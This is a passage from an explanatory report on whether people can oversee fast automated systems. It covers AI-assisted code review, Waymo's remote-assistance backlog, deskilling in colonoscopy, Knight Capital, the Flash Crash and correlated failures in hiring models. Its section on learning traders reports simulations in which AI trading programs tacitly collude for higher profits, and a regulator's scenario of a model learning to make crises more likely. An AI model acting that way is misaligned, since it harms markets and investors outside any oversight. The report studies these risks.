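These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the lost review did not matter. A change is reverted only after someone notices a fault, so thinner review could hide faults and thereby keep the revert rate low. He and colleagues had no data on outages or long-term maintainability, and they warn that the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes. A rare but severe fault of the kind discussed in the previous section would barely affect any of these averages. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools. AI may not have caused the whole increase in output, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

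Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among the most automated contributors, called fleet operators in the paper, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was only about 50% even before agentic coding tools came into use, so AI explains at most part of why it is low.

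*On Autopilot?* (2026) found, in another open-source sample, that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI tool closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for purely human work. He and colleagues found the opposite on speed, with AI-written changes waiting longer. Review habits seem to differ so much between projects that no single figure describes AI's effect on them.

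### When every request arrives at once

The company had months to adapt its review to the rising volume, but Waymo's robotaxi fleet in San Francisco had a few hours during a power cut on Saturday 20 December 2025. The cut hit large parts of the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed driverless Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

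Waymo published its own account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and the slow responses sometimes added to congestion. Waymo does not say how many cars sent requests at once, how many people were answering or how long the cars waited, so outsiders cannot work out how far demand exceeded capacity.

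Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 1,000 self-driving cars. If each car asks for human help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute, about eight people are busy at any time. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the fleet needs 100 people. A company that staffs for the average, even with a generous margin, will fall behind within minutes.

Some stopped robotaxis also blocked others, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for remote staff if their system treats each car as a separate case.

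Waymo paused its service in the area, instructed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. The confirmation checks dated from the company's early deployment, and Waymo said it was refining them to match its current scale. It announced no increase in the number of people who answer confirmation requests. Its main remedy was to reduce how often the cars requested confirmation. This may well be safe, given how many junctions the cars crossed that day, but Waymo has not published the error rates that an outsider would need to judge it.

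### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Even a reviewer with enough time can make mistakes by trusting an automated system too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow such a system when other available information shows that it is mistaken. People may act on a wrong recommendation, as when a clerk at the wholesaler approves a second payment because the agent marked the invoice as new. They may also overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a clerk never looks at the supplier's account because the agent flagged nothing.

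In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate because they consider human operators unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks they could not specify how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but people cannot keep their attention for long on a process in which almost nothing happens. They are also poorly prepared to take over, because they get little practice while the system does the work.

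If a machine takes over 99% of the 1,000 cases a person used to handle each year, that person is left with the ten it could not handle, and may have little time to find out what the machine was doing. Bainbridge observed that the first operators of an automated plant often do well because they learned the work by hand. Their successors never had that training, so the loss of skill may not show until the first group retires. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least experience of failure.

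In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots hand-fly a simulated landing approach using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Automation is only one cause of the difference between the groups. The airline had not assigned pilots to fleets at random, and long-haul pilots lack practice partly because they fly fewer, longer trips.

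For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested a small sample of 16 airline pilots. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed, which are closer to the skills that a reviewer of AI output needs.

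### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

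Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial, with the date of each examination determining whether the tool was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

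If the fall is real, it also affects how to read earlier trials. In the later period, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, but the rate with AI was no better than their unaided rate a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing detection with AI to unaided detection that AI use had already lowered.

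The fall may have other causes, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the tool's introduction to 1,382 after it. The doctors may have seen different patients or worked faster. The study has no data on how long they inspected the bowel, so ordinary overload remains a possible explanation. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, a pattern chance alone would tend to produce. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often per examination as before.

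Loss of skill through lack of practice is a doubtful explanation. After the AI tool arrived, the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. If so, three months of part-time AI use is also unlikely to have eroded those skills. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, and another in which readers of breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

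In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors were shifting their skill to other tasks. A doctor who can rely on a tool to spot growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what a growth is. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

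A prospective trial in Norway has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between this final rate and the starting rate was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors.

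The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a lapse in attention might have faded once the tool was gone. The Norwegian result is also imprecise enough that, for the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

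Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool's introduction and some doctors improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but over three years doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI. On Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI performed better in later examinations, though they compared only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. On present evidence, unaided performance may drop while a tool is in regular use, but a lasting loss of skill is unproven.

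### Sampling, tiers of risk and automated review

Those who think review can keep up have a good reply to the arithmetic at the start of this section. Organisations can check a sample to measure quality, send the riskiest actions to people, and leave part of the checking to software, so reviewers don't have to check everything or pick actions at random.

Random sampling is a good way to measure a system's failure rate. If 3,000 randomly chosen actions include no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whether the system takes 100,000 actions a day or a billion. Manufacturers have used sampling to accept or reject batches of goods since the 1920s. But reviewers who check 100 out of 100,000 actions see, on average, only one in 1,000 of the bad ones, and the rest take effect. Sampling is therefore best suited to harms that an organisation can tolerate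 for a while and correct later.

Sorting actions by risk can help more. If 1% of a system's 10,000 hourly actions account for 90% of the possible harm, five reviewers who together check 100 actions an hour can review all of the risky ones. But it is hard to know in advance which actions those are. A wholesaler that required a signature only on payments above €5,000 would have let through duplicate payments of €1,500 indefinitely. Waymo's confirmation checks also sort by risk, since the cars handle most dark junctions alone and ask only when in doubt. Waymo says this worked during smaller power cuts, but it fell behind when a much larger one caused a spike in requests. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide beforehand which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. They consider it an open question how best to divide scarce human attention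 across AI output.

The strongest evidence for partly automated review comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The tool serves as a second observer, and the doctor decides what to do about each mark. It also produces false alarms. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors using AI remove about 11% to 39% more growths that turn out to be harmless. Many of the additional adenomas are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the tools reduce cancer or deaths. The Norwegian trial found no benefit for experienced doctors. There is less evidence on AI review of code. The software company's stable revert rate is encouraging, but He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

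Van de Sande and colleagues recommend protecting skill through regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell despite plenty of such practice, so practice alone may not be enough if the underlying problem is attention. Separate records would at least show a decline, but slowly. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. A single doctor working at the Polish doctors' initial pace of about 42 examinations in three months would need almost five years to complete the second set. A hospital could detect a decline sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but the pooled results would not show which doctors need training.

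## Automated trading: failures that outrun intervention

A broker with a faulty trading program may have only minutes before the losses threaten the firm, whereas a hospital that suspects its doctors are losing skill can spend months collecting evidence. Exchanges record orders to a fraction of a second, and regulators have published detailed investigations of the worst failures. Automated trading is therefore an unusually well-documented example of systems doing harm faster than people can stop them.

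### Loss as rate times delay

In the wholesaler's case, the loss before the stop was the number of failures per day times the cost of each times the delays in days. If h stands for the harm done per minute and T for the total delay in minutes, the formula becomes

L = h × T

A firm can also turn it round to find out how much time it has:

longest affordable delay = largest affordable loss / h

Suppose a broker can survive a loss of $50 million and its program is losing $10 million a minute. Its staff have five minutes to complete all four steps. If the program traded ten times faster, they would have 30 seconds, which is hardly enough to read an alert and find out which system sent it. At that speed, people have to decide beforehand, by setting a limit at which software halts the program.

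Delay costs even more when each loss triggers more losses. If the rate of loss doubles every minute, the total loss after T minutes is proportional to 2^T − 1. Stopping after five minutes instead of ten then prevents about 97% of the loss, compared with 50% when the rate is steady.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, explains why people often fail to intervene in time. The book grew out of his work on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and describes systems by two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. *Tight coupling* means that there is little time or slack between a fault in one part and its effect on the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait a few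 days. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may have to act before they understand what is happening.

Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning that they result from the system's structure, even if they are rare and the staff are careful. He also doubted that more safety devices would help much, since each adds parts that can interact in new ways.

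Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied to Perrow with studies of organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems with few serious accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, had people check one another's work, encouraged staff to report mistakes, and let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons and found so many near misses that he largely sided with Perrow.

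The disagreement is hard to settle because a long record without accidents could reflect either skill or luck, and Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen. It is more useful to ask whether ordinary discipline would have prevented a particular failure, and whether the people present could have understood it in time.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which sets out the findings of the US securities regulator, the SEC, the trouble began in a program called SMARS, which took large "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's system and sent them to exchanges as smaller "child" orders.

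The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that SMARS could take part. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated.

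Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. The gradual rollout could reveal little, because the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August. When the market opened that morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders.

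Knight could have noticed the fault before it did any damage. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them in the 89 minutes before the market opened, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring software did not display the account's limit or issue automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

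Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old Power Peg code to handle the flagged orders on those servers too. This rollback made the failure worse because the earlier version contained the fault. If orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, up to eight times as many new parent orders would then have gone wrong.

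In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10.2 million per minute. At that average rate, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

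The true saving is uncertain because much of Knight's loss depended on the prices at which it could later unwind its positions, rather than accruing minute by minute. Its own trading also moved those prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. A position one-ninth the size would therefore probably have cost less than one-ninth as much to unwind.

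An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than any person. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated but had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion and grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, with an expected loss of around $140,000.

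Perrow's theory explains Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading well, but better discipline could probably have prevented it. Keeping old code, moving a counter, reusing a flag and missing a server were each minor, and their combined effect was hard to see while the market was open. Perrow would expect the failed rollback, since people had to act before they understood the problem. But the SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, and had responded with fixes for that particular error. A high-reliability organisation would have treated that loss as a warning about all its trading systems.

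### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Knight's failure lay in one firm's software, but two years earlier share prices had collapsed and recovered within about half an hour even though most of the programs involved were working as intended. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written jointly with staff of the futures regulator, the CFTC, reports that share indices already down over 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduced an edited version of the report's summary.

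The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

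High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little, bought many of the first contracts. They soon resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

A simple model shows why a volume target can feed on itself. Let V be the volume from unrelated trading and s the program's own sales. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands k times in all. If the program keeps to its 9% target,

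s = 0.09 × (V + k × s), so s = 0.09 × V / (1 − 0.09 × k)

With k = 1, the program sells about 10% as many contracts as everyone else trades. With k = 6 it sells 20%, and with k = 10 it sells 90%. Above about 11, sales never settle at a steady level, and each round of selling triggers a larger one. The real program was less explosive because it measured volume over a full minute, but the model explains why the regulators warned that high volume does not show that a market can absorb more sales.

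From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-Mini fell by about 3%. It then fell another 1.7% in only 15 seconds, about nine times as fast. In those seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, a pattern the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. The value of outstanding buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of its level that morning. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, reported a fall of 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second.

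At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. Although too short for a committee to act, the pause was long by the standards of trading programs, and it gave buyers time to place orders without competing to be the fastest. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while the price rose, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. We cannot tell from one such event whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

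The pause did not apply to individual shares, where a different failure was under way. To protect themselves, many firms had set their trading systems to halt automatically when prices moved unusually far. These halts went off at about the same time. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real, how much their firms had lost, and whether exchanges might later cancel their trades. Some firms returned with smaller offers, and a significant number left the market completely.

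Each firm had sensibly used its own kill switch, but together the shutdowns removed the buyers that other sellers depended on. Some market orders could be filled only against *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote, so shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. Stopping automated systems is therefore a seriously limited remedy, because a market may depend on some of the systems that their owners want to switch off.

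After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled every trade priced at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 pm level. This covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. The repair was possible because exchanges record who traded what and can reverse those records, but it was incomplete. An investor who had sold at a 50% loss got nothing back. Fear of cancellation had also led some firms to withdraw from the market, since a firm that buys shares and sells them on can be left exposed if only one of the two trades is cancelled.

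### Who caused the crash?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Andrei Kirilenko was then an economist at the CFTC, and he and his co-authors had access to confidential records of every E-Mini trade. They classified 16 of the 15,422 active accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts had made up about 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash.

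The fast traders behaved on 6 May much as they had before. Their holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, and on both ordinary days and the day of the crash they shed about 0.5% of them each second, enough to halve a position in about 140 seconds. They had far too little capacity to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. They also tended to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved, which costs slower traders money in calm markets and can speed up a fall in volatile ones. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore recommended short automatic pauses instead of a tax on fast trading. Other researchers cannot check the results because the data are confidential.

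The exchange operator, CME Group (2010), objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund company, noting that the company's orders made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and that over half of its selling took place as prices rose. Both claims may be true even if the program contributed to the fall. Much of the volume in those minutes came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net and long-term buyers bought about 50,000, which left a gap of 30,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in that time, which was a small part of the trading but about as large as the whole gap.

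In 2016, a court ordered the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao to pay over $38 million for manipulating prices. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance of orders on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash. His program placed large sell orders that he did not intend to carry out. Hedgeweek reports that they made up 20 to 29% of all waiting sell orders before he cancelled them at 2:40 pm New York time. He may have helped make the market fragile, but the steepest fall came about five minutes after he cancelled the orders.

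Another explanation concerns the links between markets. Normally, when the E-Mini falls below the value of the underlying shares, traders buy the contract and sell the shares, which brings the prices together. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that this trade broke down and left the seller with only the buyers on one exchange. One of them later wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that the true cause is still not understood. This is a concern for controllability because the people watching the screens had only minutes to work out what investigators could not agree on after years with nearly complete records.

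### Limits, kill functions and cancellation rules

Regulators responded with measures that act on different parts of the formula. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have pre-trade controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

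This rule was already in force when Knight's program failed, but it did little because Knight had not connected its limit to SMARS. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

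The European Union's equivalent, usually called RTS 6, has applied since 2018 under its MiFID II trading law. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The rule shortens the time to notice and act, but the firm still has to decide when to use the function. Cancelling unexecuted orders also does not reverse completed trades. At Knight, cancelling orders would have helped only if someone had also stopped SMARS from sending new ones.

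US exchanges first paused trading for five minutes in any large share that moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these pauses with *price bands*, which prevent trades outside a moving range. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains that the range for most large shares in 2015 was 5% above and below a reference price based on the previous five minutes of trading. The range was twice as wide just after the opening and just before the close. If a share's reference price was $40, nobody could buy or sell it below $38 or above $42. If sellers were still offering it at $38 after 15 seconds and nobody would buy, trading paused for at least five minutes.

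A price band can act before any person has noticed a problem, and it prevents trades at a penny, so they don't have to be cancelled afterwards. For trades that still go wrong, the SEC approved more objective cancellation standards in September 2010, so that firms would know beforehand which trades might be cancelled. That predictability gives firms less reason to leave the market in a crisis.

### When the halts spread disorder

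Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for BlackRock, a large issuer of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), described Monday 24 August 2015 as the first real test of these reforms. An ETF holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. After heavy falls in markets abroad, the E-Mini dropped to its own 5% limit before the US stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

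That morning, the price bands and related rules set off 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the funds' prices plunged while safeguards against a panic kept nearly half of the shares the funds held from starting to trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

These safeguards interfered with one another. Specialised trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When many of those shares are not trading, the firms cannot tell what the fund is worth or protect themselves by selling the shares. They offer less for the fund or withdraw, so its price falls until it hits its own band and the fund halts too. One fund of low-volatility shares halted five times between 9:30 and 10:00, and usually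 traded for only about 15 seconds between halts.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than that of The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, which concluded from the SEC's findings that the opening procedures and trading rules were to blame. All Nasdaq shares opened on time, yet the fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was extremely volatile. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halt. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to halt as those with the smallest, and that funds whose buyers and sellers had withdrawn most were five times as likely to halt as those least affected. Halts can explain some of this withdrawal, but they do not explain why so many people wanted to sell at the opening.

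Still, the episode fits Perrow's warning about safety devices. A price band that was reasonable for one share affected funds that depended on hundreds of shares. Regulators later required other exchanges to wait for a share's home exchange to reopen it after a halt. In 2019 the SEC made the price bands permanent and ended the doubling of their width after the market opens.

### Traders that learn

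The programs in these cases followed rules that people had written. Newer systems can learn a trading strategy from experience, and language models can read news and recommend or place trades. Many such systems might learn to behave alike without any of them sending an erroneous order, and limits on price and size do not address that possibility.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several self-learning programs traded on private information. The programs did not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they came to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition and made larger profits. In some conditions, they learned to respond to signs of aggressive trading in a way that made it unprofitable. In others, a few bad results from random price movements led all of them to give up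 aggressive strategies too early. No single trade in such a market looks wrong, so nothing would trigger a kill function. The harm may accumulate slowly, but it could go unnoticed for years.

Experiments on herding are more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve System, repeated a classic laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value and could see how others had traded. The models relied more on their own hints than people had, so they followed the crowd less. But the researchers could induce them to herd by explicitly guiding them towards profitable decisions in settings where following others made money. The result is encouraging about panic, but it is weak evidence about models that all read the same news, because each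 participant in this simple game received a separate hint.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that widespread use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also considered whether a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. These are scenarios, and the committee gave no example of a market crisis caused by such a model.

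There appears to be no reliable public figure for the share of trades that learning systems or language models decide. The large share of volume that Kirilenko and colleagues measured came from fast programs in 2010, so it can't be used to estimate the share of learning systems or language models today. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI content had appeared in over half of new patent applications for algorithmic trading each year since 2020, up from 19% in 2017, but many patents never lead to a working product. In a UK survey published in November 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that only 2% of financial firms' uses of AI made fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered everything from fraud detection to customer service and counted each use equally, regardless of how many decisions it made. In October 2025 the Financial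 Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked comparable data.

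## Shared models and suppliers: failures that happen everywhere at once

Organisations that share a component, such as a language model, a security program or a cloud service, can fail together because a fault in the component reaches all of them. Those that might otherwise have helped are then in trouble too. The cause is simpler than in 2010, when the trading firms that left the market together each ran their own software and happened to react alike.

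### How correlation changes the number of failures

Suppose N users each fail on a given day with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two users' failures. If failures are independent, r is 0, and if users always fail together, r is 1. The average number of failures is Np for any value of r, but

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The variance measures how far the daily count tends to stray from its average. Each user contributes p(1 − p), and correlation adds r × p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 others.

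If 1,000 hospitals each use patient-record software that breaks down on one day in 1,000, they average one breakdown a day between them. If the hospitals run separate systems that fail independently, the variance in the daily number of breakdowns is about 1. Six or more hospitals have breakdowns on the same day only about once in four and a half years, and their neighbours can take urgent patients. If every hospital depends on one component and its software fails only when that component does, the average is the same but the variance is about 1,000. On average, 999 days in 1,000 pass without a breakdown, and on the remaining day all 1,000 hospitals have one, so none can take another's urgent patients.

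Even a small correlation matters when N is large. With r at 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in the records of any two hospitals, the variance is 11 times as high as with independent failures. Two arrangements can produce that variance. The hospitals might belong to groups of about eleven, each with its own supplier. Or they might have separate systems plus one common component that takes down all 1,000 about once in 270 years. A health ministry could cope fairly easily with an outage at eleven hospitals, so it needs to know which components hospitals share as well as how often their systems fail together.

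### Monoculture in hiring

Researchers have studied shared decision software mostly in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses *algorithmic monoculture* to mean a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single crop does well until a disease arrives. The paper shows that monoculture can do harm without any such shock, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

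In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each from a pool of three, only one of whom is good. Each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A human recruiter recognises the good candidate half the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. An algorithm recognises the good candidate 70% of the time and otherwise also ranks at random. With two human recruiters, one of the firms hires the good candidate in 91.7% of cases, because the second recruiter can make up for the first one's mistake. If both firms use the algorithm, this falls to 90%, because the second firm uses the same ranking, mistakes included.

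Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. If one firm adopts it alone, its chance of getting the good candidate rises from 46% to 54%. Once both have adopted it, each has a 45% chance, and a firm that went back to its human recruiter would have only 41%.

The overall loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a somewhat different hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

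Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the applicants instead of the firms. They use *outcome homogenisation* for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker, and measure it as a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere / share expected from independent failures

If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject the same 0.8% of applicants. If all three wrongly reject 8% instead, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 10. In the experiments, systems that shared training data reliably had higher ratios. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Developers who trained only a small final layer on top of the shared model got more homogeneous results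 than those who retrained the model itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap in rejections is legitimate, because all the employers had the same job description and a poor match for one was a poor match for the rest.

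Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that exclusion from interviews is the wrong thing to count. If the number of jobs is fixed, every system leaves the same number of people without one, and the runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next. They also argue that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because outcomes depend directly on one ranking rather than on the interaction of many. That would make the system easier to control, provided that somebody outside the supplier can inspect the ranking and require a change.

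### Language models that make the same mistakes

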